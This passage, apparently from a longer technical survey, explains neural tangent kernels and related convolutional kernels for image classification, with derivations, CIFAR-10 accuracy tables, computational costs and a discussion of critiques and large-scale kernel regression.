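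The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of these gradients for two images. The derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $\sqrt{2/m}\,\max(0,w_j\cdot x)$. The derivative with respect to $w_j$ is $\sqrt{2/m}\,a_j\,x$ if $w_j\cdot x>0$ and zero otherwise. Multiplying the matching derivatives for $x$ and $x'$ and adding them up gives

$$\frac2m\sum_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x)\max(0,w_j\cdot x')\;+\;x\cdot x'\,\frac2m\sum_j a_j^2\,\mathbf 1[w_j\cdot x>0]\,\mathbf 1[w_j\cdot x'>0],$$

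where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both sums are averages over independent neurons, so they converge to their expected values as $m$ grows. For unit vectors with inner product $\lambda$, the limit is

$$\Theta(x,x')=k_1(\lambda)+\lambda\,k_0(\lambda),$$

$$k_1(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda(\pi-\arccos\lambda)+\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}}{\pi},\qquad k_0(\lambda)=\frac{\pi-\arccos\lambda}{\pi}.$$

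The formula for $k_0$ has a geometric explanation. The projection of a random $w$ onto the plane of $x$ and $x'$ points in a random direction. The inner product of $w$ with $x$ is positive when this projection lies in one half of the plane, and the inner product with $x'$ is positive when it lies in another half. If the angle between $x$ and $x'$ is $\varphi=\arccos\lambda$, the two halves overlap in a wedge of angle $\pi-\varphi$, so both inner products are positive with probability $(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$. Multiplying by the factor 2 in front of the sum gives $k_0$. The formula for $k_1$ comes from a longer integral of the same kind.

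### Why the kernel stays constant

The linear description is useful because the gradients hardly change when a wide network is trained. Each derivative is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so gradient descent moves each weight by an amount of that order. The output can still change by an amount of order 1, because there are about $m$ weights and moving each one changes the output by about $1/\sqrt m \cdot 1/\sqrt m = 1/m$.

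The kernel is an average over neurons, so small movements don't add up in the same way. In the first sum, each neuron's product changes by order $1/\sqrt m$, and so does their average. In the second, a neuron's contribution can jump when $w_j\cdot x$ changes sign, but only if $w_j\cdot x$ started within about $1/\sqrt m$ of zero, which is true of only a fraction of order $1/\sqrt m$ of the neurons. With 10,000 neurons, typical changes are therefore on the order of 1%, multiplied by constants that depend on the data.

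Jacot and colleagues proved the result for fully connected networks of any depth. Their proof requires a smooth non-linearity, a finite training time and layers that become infinitely wide one after another. The rectifier isn't smooth, but they expected the result to hold for it too. They also measured the kernel in rectifier networks of depth 4. After 200 training steps, it had grown visibly with 500 neurons per layer but had barely changed with 10,000.

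With a constant kernel, training has an exact solution. Let $u$ be the vector of outputs on the training images, $y$ the vector of targets and $\mathbf H$ the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training images. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the squared error gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\mathbf H\,(u-y).$$

If the network's output starts at zero, its prediction for a new image $x$ after training is $\sum_i\alpha_i\Theta(x_i,x)$ with $\alpha=\mathbf H^{-1}y$. This is kernel ridge regression with no penalty on large weights.

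### Training one layer or both

If gradient descent trains only the output weights $a_j$ and leaves the $w_j$ at their random values, only the derivatives with respect to $a_j$ serve as features, and the kernel is $k_1$ alone. It is usually called the Gaussian-process kernel, because the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights are jointly normal with this kernel as their covariance. It is the limit of the random features that Rahimi and Recht introduced, with a rectifier in place of the cosine. The tangent kernel adds the term $\lambda k_0(\lambda)$ because the hidden layer is also trained.

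For two unit vectors at an angle of 60 degrees, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\arccos\lambda=\pi/3$. This gives

$$k_1=\frac{0.5\cdot2.094+0.866}{3.142}=0.609,\qquad \lambda k_0=0.5\cdot\frac23=0.333,\qquad \Theta=0.942.$$

A vector's similarity to itself is 1 under the Gaussian-process kernel and 2 under the tangent kernel. Dividing by these values gives the two vectors a similarity of 0.61 under the Gaussian-process kernel, where only the last layer learns, and 0.47 under the tangent kernel, where both layers learn.

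The difference affects how fast the network can learn to tell the two inputs apart. The matrix $\mathbf H$ has 2 on its diagonal and 0.942 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 2.942 and 1.058. If both inputs have the target +1, the error shrinks as $e^{-2.942t}$. If one has the target +1 and the other −1, it shrinks as $e^{-1.058t}$, and 35% of the error remains at $t=1$. If only the last layer were trained, the second rate would be $1-0.609=0.391$, and 68% would remain. Jacot and colleagues show that, in general, the error splits into components along the eigenvectors of $\mathbf H$, and each component shrinks at the rate of its eigenvalue. Components with small eigenvalues can take a very long time to learn.

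### The recursion for convolutional layers

In a deeper network, the same two functions apply once per layer. A convolutional network also has to keep track of positions, so the calculation by Arora and colleagues uses tables with one entry for every pair of positions $(p,p')$, where $p$ is a position in image $x$ and $p'$ one in image $x'$. The first table holds the inner products of the 3×3-pixel patches around the two positions:

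$$\Sigma^{(0)}(p,p')=\sum_u x(p+u)\cdot x'(p'+u)$$

The sum runs over the nine offsets $u$ in a 3×3 filter, and pixels outside the image count as zero. Each layer then updates the table in two steps.

The first step accounts for the rectifier. Divide the entry $\Sigma^{(\ell-1)}(p,p')$ by $N$, the product of the norms at the two positions, to get a cosine $\lambda$. (The squared norms come from running the same recursion on each image paired with itself.) Then compute

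$$K^{(\ell)}(p,p')=\frac{N}{9}\,k_1(\lambda),\qquad \dot K^{(\ell)}(p,p')=\frac19\,k_0(\lambda).$$

The second step accounts for the next convolution, which combines neighbouring positions. It adds up entries that are shifted by the same offset in both images:

$$\Sigma^{(\ell)}(p,p')=\sum_u K^{(\ell)}(p+u,p'+u)$$

$$\Theta^{(\ell)}(p,p')=\sum_u\Big[\dot K^{(\ell)}\,\Theta^{(\ell-1)}+K^{(\ell)}\Big](p+u,\,p'+u)$$

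In the last line, the term $K^{(\ell)}$ comes from training the newest layer, and the product $\dot K^{(\ell)}\Theta^{(\ell-1)}$ carries forward the earlier layers' contribution. The recursion starts from $\Theta^{(0)}=\Sigma^{(0)}$. No convolution follows the last convolutional layer, so the calculation omits the sum over offsets there.

How the tables are reduced to one number depends on how the network ends. In the plain version, the last layer has a separate weight for every position, and the kernel is the sum of the entries with $p=p'$, which compare each position in one image only with the same position in the other. In the version with global average pooling, the network averages each channel over the whole image before the last layer, and the kernel is the average over all pairs $(p,p')$. If a cat's ear appears in the top left corner of one photograph and the bottom right corner of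 another, the pair of positions containing the ears counts only in the pooled kernel.

(The pooled kernel describes a network whose first and last layers stay at their random values. Arora and colleagues froze these two layers because they have few weights, which would move relatively far during training and could change the kernel.)

This kernel can be computed without training a network or choosing its weights, because the formulas contain only expected values over infinitely many random weights. For CIFAR-10, one computes the matrix $\mathbf H$ for the 50,000 training images and solves a system of linear equations for each of the ten classes, with a target of 0.9 for images of that class and −0.1 for all others. The kernel function does not depend on the training data, and the labels are used only in solving these systems.

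One could also approximate the kernel by drawing the weights of a finite network at random and using its gradients as random features. Arora and colleagues tried this with 128-channel networks on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and cars, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. For an 11-layer network without pooling, the random features reached 87.8% and the exact kernel 93.1%. With pooling, the random features reached 56.6% and the exact kernel 95.4%.

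### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

For their main experiment, Arora and colleagues computed the convolutional neural tangent kernel (CNTK) at five depths, counting the final fully connected layer, and trained networks of the same design with 1,024 channels per layer.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | CNTK, no pooling | Network, pooling | CNTK, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
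| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel has 11 layers and pooling, and reaches 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That was about ten points above the best earlier result for a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, which Novak and colleagues published in 2019. Most of the gain probably comes from pooling rather than from training all the layers, because the CNTK without pooling reaches at most 66.0%. Exact pooling kernels had seemed to require too much computation for a dataset as large as CIFAR-10.

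The 77.4% result is middling among the data-independent methods covered so far, one point above Xue and Roshan's random filters and about three points below a Gaussian SVM on plain scattering features. Later versions of the convolutional kernel are considerably more accurate.

The best network is 6.3 points ahead of the best kernel. Training can produce much better networks than this one, but Arora and colleagues left out most of the usual training aids to keep the comparison fair. They used no data augmentation (flipped or shifted copies of the images), batch normalisation (rescaling each channel during training), dropout (randomly switching off neurons) or weight decay (penalising large weights). They kept the learning rate fixed throughout training and used the squared error as the loss. ResNet-20, trained in the ordinary way, reaches 91.2%, almost 14 points more than the kernel. The comparison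 favours the networks in one respect, since the table gives their best result over three learning rates.

The kernel is more accurate than the trained network in the shallowest designs, with and without pooling. The three-layer network without pooling had not fitted all of its training images after 3,000 passes through the data, so incomplete training may explain part of its deficit.

Without pooling, increasing the depth from 3 to 21 layers raises the network's accuracy by almost 16 points, while the kernel's accuracy stays between 64% and 66%. Arora and colleagues conclude that finite width has benefits, and that theories based on the tangent kernel probably cannot fully explain why neural networks work so well.

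They also computed the kernels with only 2,000 training images, which requires 625 times fewer pairs of images. The best accuracy was 52.2%, and pooling still raised accuracy by eight to ten points. They suggest using such small kernels to compare network designs with little computation before training any of them.

### What one kernel value costs

The computation needed for the pooled kernel grows with the square of the number of images and the square of the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the table for each pair of images has $1{,}024^2$, or about a million, entries. The training set has 1.25 billion pairs of images, so each layer requires computing about $1.3\times10^{15}$ entries. Arora and colleagues could do this because the formulas for $k_0$ and $k_1$ apply to each entry separately, which lets graphics processors compute many entries in parallel.

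A 224×224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so the kernel for one pair takes $49^2\approx2{,}400$ times as much computation. A single table for such a pair has 2.5 billion entries, about as many as the kernel matrix for the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

ImageNet also has 25.6 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so it has about 660 times as many pairs. Together, the two factors mean that the kernel matrix requires about 1.6 million times as much computation as the one for CIFAR-10, for a network of the same depth. Shrinking the images to 64×64 pixels would reduce the computation per pair to 16 times that of CIFAR-10, but the number of pairs would stay the same.

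Without pooling, the final sum uses only entries with $p=p'$, and the recursion computes these from other entries with $p=p'$. The computation per pair of images therefore grows only linearly with the number of pixels, but this kernel is less accurate than the one with pooling.

The quadratic growth also makes data augmentation computationally demanding. Adding a mirrored copy of every training image doubles the number of images and quadruples the number of pairs, whereas a network can train on a different version of each image in every pass.

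### When a network and its kernel agree

A real network has a finite width, so its predictions can only approximate those of the kernel. Arora and colleagues proved a theorem about how close the approximation is for a fully connected rectifier network with $L$ hidden layers of equal width $m$ and random normal starting weights. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps minimises the squared error on $n$ training examples until it converges. The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of the kernel matrix must be positive, because otherwise some component of the error would never shrink.

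The theorem also multiplies the network's output by a small constant $\kappa$. An untrained network computes some random function, and training corrects this function fully only at the training examples, so part of it survives in predictions for new inputs. A small $\kappa$ makes this leftover part negligible. Under these conditions, for any test input $x$ of norm 1,

$$|f_{\text{network}}(x)-f_{\text{kernel}}(x)|\le\varepsilon$$

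with probability at least $1-\delta$, if $1/\kappa$ is a suitable polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(n/\delta)$, and $m$ is at least a certain polynomial in $1/\kappa$, $L$, $1/\lambda_0$, $n$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. Unlike the result by Jacot and colleagues, this covers finite widths and unlimited training time. But it doesn't cover convolutional networks, so it gives no guarantee for the networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

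The theorem doesn't specify the required width. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) calculated explicit widths for a related result, which he proved in a computer-checkable form. The result guarantees that training error shrinks exponentially in two-layer networks with a smooth non-linearity, the hyperbolic tangent. The proof has to avoid circular reasoning, because the kernel stays stable only if the weights move little, the weights move little only if the error shrinks quickly, and the error shrinks quickly only if the kernel is stable. Zhu therefore considers the first moment at which the weights would leave a small region around their starting values, and shows that this never happens if the network is wide enough. For 16 training examples, his bound requires between $2.5\times10^{15}$ and $5.4\times10^{15}$ neurons. Narrower networks may well behave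 the same way, but the proof doesn't cover them.

### The challenge by Liu and colleagues

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested whether the equivalence holds at a large but realistic width. They simulated 1,000 inputs of 15 numbers each, scaled to norm 1, and drew the targets from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer. Two thirds of the data served for training. They then compared networks with 10,000 neurons per hidden layer with three versions of the tangent kernel, which differ in their scaling and their treatment of constant terms. These are the root mean squared errors, averaged over 50 repetitions:

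| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Tangent kernel used to simulate the data | 0.0629 | 0.0629 |
| Tangent kernel, original 2018 version | 0.0630 | 0.0629 |
| Tangent kernel, 2019 version without constant terms | 0.0809 | 0.0836 |
| Gaussian-process kernel | 0.0634 | 0.0635 |

Adding a layer lowered the network's error by about 7%, but left two of the tangent kernels almost unchanged and made the third about 3% worse. The networks also had two to three times the error of the kernels meant to describe them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence theorem doesn't hold well in practice.

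The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Liu and colleagues trained the one-layer network for 3,000 passes through the data and the two-layer network for 6,000, so the improvement may come from longer training rather than the extra layer. They don't report the training error, and the theorem applies only once training has converged. With a learning rate of 0.002, the components with small eigenvalues may still have been far from learned, which would also help explain the large gap between the networks and the kernels. They also don't mention the small multiplier $\kappa$.

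Liu and colleagues also argue that the Gaussian-process kernel shouldn't be able to match the tangent kernels, because it describes an untrained network, which has learned nothing. But kernel regression with the Gaussian-process kernel does learn from the targets. It corresponds to training the last layer, which may be enough on simple simulated data.

The CIFAR-10 results better support Arora and colleagues' main observation. When the depth of the unpooled design increases from 11 to 21 layers, the network's accuracy rises by 6.1 points and the kernel's falls by 1.8. These networks did fit their training images, and Arora and colleagues used a multiplier of 0.05. The opposite trends don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover convolutional networks and requires enormous widths, but they mean the kernel is a poor guide to how depth affects a network of ordinary width.

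There seems to be no direct published reply to Liu and colleagues. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) defends the kernel as a baseline for very wide networks and addresses a related criticism, that the hidden layers of such networks learn nothing because each neuron barely changes. In their experiments, the change in each neuron of the last hidden layer vanishes as the width grows, but the combined change of the whole layer doesn't. Jacot and colleagues had already pointed out this collective effect, which the term $\lambda k_0(\lambda)$ measures in the two-layer kernel.

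St-Arnaud and colleagues also study depth. As a fully connected network gets deeper, the kernel distinguishes less and less between inputs outside the training set, and in the limit its predictions for them no longer depend on the data. They prove that increasing the depth slowly as the training set grows and stopping training at a suitable time can prevent this.

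## Engineered convolutional kernels

The best kernel that Arora and colleagues tested reached 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. By 2023 the record for a fixed kernel was 91.2%, matching ResNet-20. Better pooling, mirrored images, extra training data and deeper designs each added at most about three points. The largest gain, six to eight points, came from preprocessing the images using values computed from the training images.

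### Pooling and shifted images

In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) explained why global average pooling had helped the CNTK so much, and then improved on the pooling method.

Li and colleagues prove that the pooled kernel, fitted to the original images, makes the same predictions as the unpooled kernel fitted to every shifted copy of those images. Pixels shifted off one side re-enter on the other, so a 32×32 image has 1,024 such copies. Adding them all would expand CIFAR-10 to 51 million training images, far too many for a kernel matrix.

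The proof relies on symmetry. Shifting all images by the same amount doesn't change their similarities and only swaps the copies of each image among themselves. All copies of an image also have the same label, so the equations for the weights $\alpha$ look the same after the swap. Every copy of image $x_i$ must therefore get the same weight $\alpha_i$, and the prediction becomes

$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\sum_g K(x,\,gx_i),$$

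where $g$ runs over the 1,024 shifts. The inner sum is a new kernel on the original images. It compares every position in one image with every position in the other, because some shift brings any two positions together, so it equals the pooled kernel up to a constant factor.

The same proof applies to mirror images. Averaging $K(x,x')$ with the similarity between $x'$ and the mirror image of $x$ has the same effect as doubling the training set with mirrored copies, but the kernel matrix keeps its original size.

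Wrapping an image around its edges can put a cat's head at the bottom of the frame and its body at the top. Li and colleagues therefore introduced local average pooling, which allows shifts of at most $c$ pixels in each direction. The kernel is then a weighted sum over pairs of positions. Away from the edges of the image, a pair that lies $d_1$ pixels apart horizontally and $d_2$ vertically has a weight proportional to

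$$(2c+1-d_1)(2c+1-d_2),$$

and the weight is zero if either distance exceeds $2c$. With $c=4$, identical positions have weight 81, positions three pixels apart in one direction have weight 54, and positions nine pixels apart have no weight. The CNTK recursion computes all these entries anyway, so local pooling needs no extra computation.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to local pooling, because two shifts of four pixels make a shift of eight, which isn't allowed. The evidence for it is experimental. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies for kernels with eight convolutional layers:

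| Largest shift $c$ | Tangent kernel | Tangent kernel, flips | Gaussian-process kernel | Gaussian-process kernel, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pooling) | 66.3% | 69.9% | 65.5% | 69.4% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 81.5% |
| 12 | 79.8% | 81.3% | 80.6% | 82.1% |
| 16 | 79.7% | 81.4% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| 24 | 78.2% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 80.5% |
| 32 (global pooling) | 77.4% | 79.1% | 77.9% | 79.7% |

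A shift of four pixels gives almost all the benefit of global pooling, and shifts of 12 to 16 pixels add another two or three points. The best value depends on how the photographs are framed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of centred pictures of clothes, $c=4$ worked best.

The Gaussian-process kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network, does slightly better than the tangent kernel in most settings with pooling. Training all the layers of such a network evidently brings no advantage here.

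### Adding a layer of patches

The kernel that reached 82.2% in the table depends on the training images only through a standard shift and rescaling of the pixel values. To improve on this result, Li and colleagues put a layer of filters made from random image patches in front of the kernel, following the design of Coates, Lee and Ng. They cut 2,048 patches of 5×5 pixels from the training images, whitened them and added their mirror images. Each filter again has two rectified outputs, so an image becomes a 28×28 grid with 8,192 channels. The kernel then compares these grids instead of the pixels.

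Accuracy rose to 87.3% without flips and 88.9% with them, close to AlexNet's 89.1%. Recht and colleagues had reached only 85.6% with a linear classifier on a much larger set of patches. Combining the patches with the deep kernel beats either one alone by more than three points, so the two contribute different things. Li and colleagues expected that more patches would bring the kernel close to modern networks, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

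(They report test accuracy for every combination of depth and shift, so 88.9% is the best of 20 results on the test set. The selection can't have inflated it much, because several neighbouring settings are within 0.3 points.)

### Kernels without tangents

Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, left out the tangent part and built kernels from three simple operations. Two of them, the 3×3 convolution and the rectifier, are the same as in the CNTK recursion, which updates a table with one entry for every pair of positions. The third, average pooling, now happens between layers as well as at the end. It merges each 2×2 block of positions into one, so each entry of the new table is an average of 16 old entries. The first pooling step also saves computation by shrinking the table from about a million entries to 65,536.

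In some kernels, Shankar and colleagues replaced the rectifier's $N k_1(\lambda)$ with $N e^{\lambda-1}$, where $N$ is the product of the two vectors' norms and $\lambda$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The factor $e^{\lambda-1}$ is a Gaussian kernel on the vectors scaled to length one.

The two non-linearities are very similar. At an angle of 60 degrees, $k_1(0.5)=0.609$ and $e^{-0.5}=0.607$. At 90 degrees they are 0.318 and 0.368. Shankar and colleagues found the Gaussian version slightly faster to compute and more numerically stable.

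The order of operations comes from the Myrtle networks, a family of simple, accurate networks by David Page. Shankar and colleagues removed batch normalisation and replaced max pooling with average pooling, so that every remaining step has an exact counterpart in the kernel. This let them compare kernels with trained networks of the same layout. CIFAR-10.1 in the table is Recht and colleagues' set of 2,000 new test images.

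| Design | Kernel, CIFAR-10 | Kernel, CIFAR-10.1 | Network, CIFAR-10 | Network, CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel on whole images | 57.4% | – | – | – |
| Five layers, no whitening | 77.7% | 62.2% | 87.8% | 75.8% |
| Five layers | 85.8% | 71.6% | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| Seven layers | 86.6% | 73.1% | 90.2% | 79.7% |
| Ten layers | 87.5% | 74.5% | 91.2% | 79.9% |
| Ten layers, Gaussian non-linearity | 88.2% | 75.1% | – | – |
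| Ten layers, flips (kernel: Gaussian) | 89.8% | 78.3% | 93.4% | 84.8% |
| Ten layers, flips, crops and cutout | – | – | 96.0% | 89.8% |

Comparing small regions in several layers, instead of whole images pixel by pixel, adds about 20 points of accuracy. Whitening adds 8.1 points, going from five layers to ten adds 1.7, the Gaussian non-linearity adds 0.7, and flips add 1.6.

Whitening helps the kernel far more than the network, which gains only two points from it. This is probably because whitening is a linear operation, and a trained network can learn a suitable linear operation in its first layer. A fixed kernel has no learned first layer, so it can't make this adjustment itself.

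Two small additions account for about half a point of the kernels' accuracy in the rows with whitening. One estimates the whitening from both the training images and randomly altered copies of them. The other, leave-one-out tilting, predicts each training label from all the other images and subtracts 0.3 times this prediction from the target. Shankar and colleagues chose the factor 0.3 to maximise accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so the 89.8% is slightly optimistic. But tilting also gained about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10.1, which suggests that the gain doesn't come only from fitting the CIFAR-10 test set.

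With ten layers and flipped training images, the trained network is 3.6 points ahead of the kernel. The lead grows to 6.2 points when the network also trains on random crops and on images with a square cut out. Shankar and colleagues couldn't add these changes to the kernel's training data, because a hundred altered copies of each image would make the matrix 10,000 times larger. Their largest kernel matrices already took about 1,000 hours to compute on a graphics processor.

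On CIFAR-100, the same kernel reaches 68.2% with flips. The matching network reaches 71.4%, or 74.7% with batch normalisation.

Leaving out the tangents doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on other data either. Shankar and colleagues compared the tangent kernel with an ordinary Gaussian kernel on 90 small tabular datasets. With equally careful tuning, the tangent kernel averaged 83.2% accuracy and the Gaussian kernel 83.4%. An earlier comparison favoured the tangent kernel, but both kernels were tuned on a single split of the data, which makes the result noisier.

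### The new test images

Kernels and networks are all less accurate on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10, but their ranking stays the same. The gap between the best kernel and the best network grows from 6.2 to 11.5 points, which might suggest that kernels generalize less well to new images.

But a kernel and a network with equal accuracy on the original test set show similar drops in accuracy. The ten-layer Gaussian kernel with flips and the five-layer network both reach 89.8% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.1, the kernel reaches 78.3% and the network 79.0%, a difference of 14 images out of 2,000, which is well within the range of chance. The kernels' larger drop seems to come from their lower original accuracy rather than from anything specific to kernels.

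### A million training images

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, trained kernels on augmented datasets, as is usual for networks. This required computing a much larger kernel matrix and solving a much larger system of equations.

Computing the matrix is the easier part to distribute, because each similarity depends on only two images. Adlam and colleagues split the matrix into blocks of 5,000×5,000 entries, computed the blocks on many graphics processors and saved them to disk. For five million images, half of the symmetric matrix takes about 100 terabytes.

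Solving $\mathbf K\alpha=y$ directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of images. The conjugate gradient method instead improves an approximate solution step by step, and each step only requires multiplying $\mathbf K$ by a vector. Many machines can share this work, with each holding a few blocks of $\mathbf K$ and multiplying them by the matching parts of the vector.

The two-image example from the first section shows how it works. The equations were

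$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The iteration starts at $\alpha=(0,0)$. The error in the equations, called the residual, is $r=(1,-1)$, and the first step goes in this direction. The best step length is $r\cdot r/(r\cdot\mathbf Kr)=2/3$, which gives $\alpha=(0.667,-0.667)$ and leaves a residual of $(1/3,\,1/3)$. The next direction is this residual plus one ninth of the previous direction, or $(4/9,\,2/9)$. This fraction makes the two directions $p$ and $q$ conjugate, meaning $p\cdot\mathbf Kq=0$, so the second step doesn't undo any progress from the first. A step of length 0.3 in the new direction reaches the exact solution, $\alpha=(0.8,-0.6)$.

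With a million images, conjugate gradients could take a million steps to reach an exact solution, but it usually reaches a good approximation in far fewer. Convolutional kernels are difficult because their eigenvalues differ by several orders of magnitude, and the method is slow to correct errors in directions with small eigenvalues. Adlam and colleagues therefore first transform the equations with a rough approximation of the kernel matrix, a step called preconditioning. They also tried four methods that need less computation because they replace the matrix with a simpler one. On 1.6 million images, all four were clearly less accurate than conjugate gradients.

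A kernel based on the ten-layer Myrtle design reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.4% on CIFAR-10.1 after training on a million images. These were 20 versions of each CIFAR-10 training image, each made by changing one randomly chosen property, such as brightness, contrast or sharpness, and then applying a random crop and a random flip.

This is 1.4 points above Shankar and colleagues' result, but not all of the gain comes from the extra images. Adlam and colleagues also adjusted the design, including the filter sizes, the number of layers and the strength of the whitening. They chose these settings by testing many variants on 1,280 training images, so the labels had some influence on the kernel itself.

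Augmentation makes a much larger difference for a kernel without pooling. In Li and colleagues' experiments, such a kernel reached 70.5% with flips alone. A similar one reached 81.3% with the twentyfold training set, although whitening probably also contributed. One would expect such a gain from the equivalence between pooling and shifted images, because the random crops supply the shifts that the kernel does not account for.

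### Convolutional kernel networks, with and without labels

A related line of work began before the tangent kernel. Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues (2014), in *Convolutional Kernel Networks*, defined a kernel that compares the patch $x_p$ at every position $p$ in one image with the patch $x'_{p'}$ at every position $p'$ in the other:

$$K(x,x')=\sum_{p,p'}\|x_p\|\,\|x'_{p'}\|\;e^{-\|p-p'\|^2/2\beta^2}\;e^{-\|\tilde x_p-\tilde x'_{p'}\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

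The tilde means that the patch has been scaled to length one. A pair of patches contributes to the kernel if the patches look alike and lie at similar positions. The constant $\beta$ sets how far apart the patches may be, so it has the same role as the largest shift $c$ in local average pooling. Applying the construction to its own output gives further layers.

Mairal and colleagues approximated this kernel with a limited number of filters, whose outputs have inner products close to the kernel's values. They fitted the filters to pairs of patches from training images and used labels only to train the support vector machine at the end. The method reached 82.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to Shankar and colleagues.

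Mairal (2016), in *End-to-End Kernel Learning with Supervised Convolutional Kernel Networks*, simplified the fitting and added a version that does use labels. Both versions compute the same kind of features. Let $Z$ be a matrix whose columns are filters of length one, and let $\kappa$ be the function $e^{a(u-1)}$, applied to each entry separately, with a constant $a$. The features of a patch $x$ are

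$$\psi(x)=\|x\|\;\kappa(Z^TZ)^{-1/2}\;\kappa\!\left(Z^T\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right).$$

This is a convolution followed by a non-linearity and then a 1×1 convolution. The matrix $\kappa(Z^TZ)^{-1/2}$ corrects for similarities between the filters, so that the inner product of two patches' features equals the kernel if both patches are among the filters, and approximates it if both are close to filters.

The unsupervised version uses the centroids of a k-means clustering of image patches as its filters. The supervised version adjusts the filters in all layers by gradient descent to lower the classification loss. This makes it a trained network in an unusual form, so only the unsupervised version belongs in a comparison of fixed features. Thiry and colleagues list 86.2% for a two-layer unsupervised version and 89.8% for a nine-layer supervised one.

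Training with labels helps most when the network has few filters. *Kernel-based Translations of Convolutional Networks* (2019) compared supervised and unsupervised versions of a deeper design with at most 128 filters per layer. On CIFAR-10, the unsupervised version reached only 44% to 59% of the supervised version's accuracy with the same number of filters. It might need more than 16 times as many filters to match the supervised version's accuracy.

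### How much of the accuracy comes from formulas

Every fixed kernel above 83% accuracy uses patches or whitening estimated from training images. Thiry and colleagues listed the accuracy of several methods with and without such a step. Their list also includes a linearised network of ordinary width, which Samarin and colleagues tested in 2020.

| Method | Data-independent | Gain from data | Total | What comes from the data |
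|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process kernel with local pooling and flips (Li and colleagues) | 82.2% | 6.7 | 88.9% | Patches |
| Two-layer convolutional kernel network (Mairal) | 81.1% | 5.1 | 86.2% | Patches |
| One layer of filters (Thiry and colleagues) | 78.6% | 8.1 | 86.7% | Patches |
| Five-layer kernel (Shankar and colleagues) | 77.7% | 8.1 | 85.8% | Whitening |
| Linearised network (Samarin and colleagues) | 65.6% | 13.2 | 78.8% | End-to-end training |

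(Thiry and colleagues label the first row "NTK", but the 82.2% and 88.9% are results for the Gaussian-process kernel. The last row isn't comparable with the others, because its gain comes from training with labels.)

In 2014, Oyallon and Mallat reached 81.5% with wavelet scattering and a Gaussian SVM, without using labels to select features. Five years of work on infinitely wide networks improved on this by less than one point when the kernel used nothing from the training images.

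The table supports Thiry and colleagues' view of the data-driven step for the designs tried so far, but it doesn't establish an upper limit for data-independent kernels. Shankar and colleagues report no result for their ten-layer kernel without whitening. The extra layers, the Gaussian non-linearity and flips together added four points to the accuracy of the five-layer kernel with whitening. If they add as much without whitening, the ten-layer kernel would reach about 82%, matching the best data-independent result in the table.

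These classifiers are therefore only partly "fixed by formula". A formula without fitted weights turns two whitened images into a similarity, but the whitening matrix is estimated from the training set. Adlam and colleagues whiten whole images of 3,072 numbers, so this symmetric matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries, about 17 times the number of weights in ResNet-20. Li and colleagues' 2,048 patches contain about 150,000 numbers.

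Unlike trained weights, these constants come from a short procedure that needs no labels, either computing a covariance matrix or cutting out patches at random. The test with ImageNet patches showed that the patches depend little on the particular dataset. The same may be true of whitening, but none of these experiments tested it.

### ImageNet and the 91.2% record

As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a full ImageNet result for any of the deep kernels described here, exact or approximate. In 2021, Thiry and colleagues knew of no ImageNet test of the kernels by Mairal, Li or Shankar and their colleagues. The patch features that Thiry and colleagues used correspond to a single-layer kernel.

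Adlam and colleagues came closest with Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels in 200 classes. Their kernel reached 44.7% accuracy, compared with the 43.1% they quote for a ResNet-18 and 45.4% for a newer network. The kernel was competitive only with these networks trained without data augmentation, which usually improves a network's accuracy.

Adlam and colleagues considered ImageNet "not far from reach" because it has fewer training images than they had already handled. At 32×32 pixels this seems right. The Myrtle kernel takes about 300 hours on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and would take roughly 200,000 hours for ImageNet, which has more pairs of images, but their run with 1.6 million images must have taken even longer. At 224×224 pixels, however, ImageNet would take nearly 500 million hours, or more than 50,000 years on one processor. Its 1,000 classes would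 also require solving 100 times as many systems of equations as CIFAR-10.

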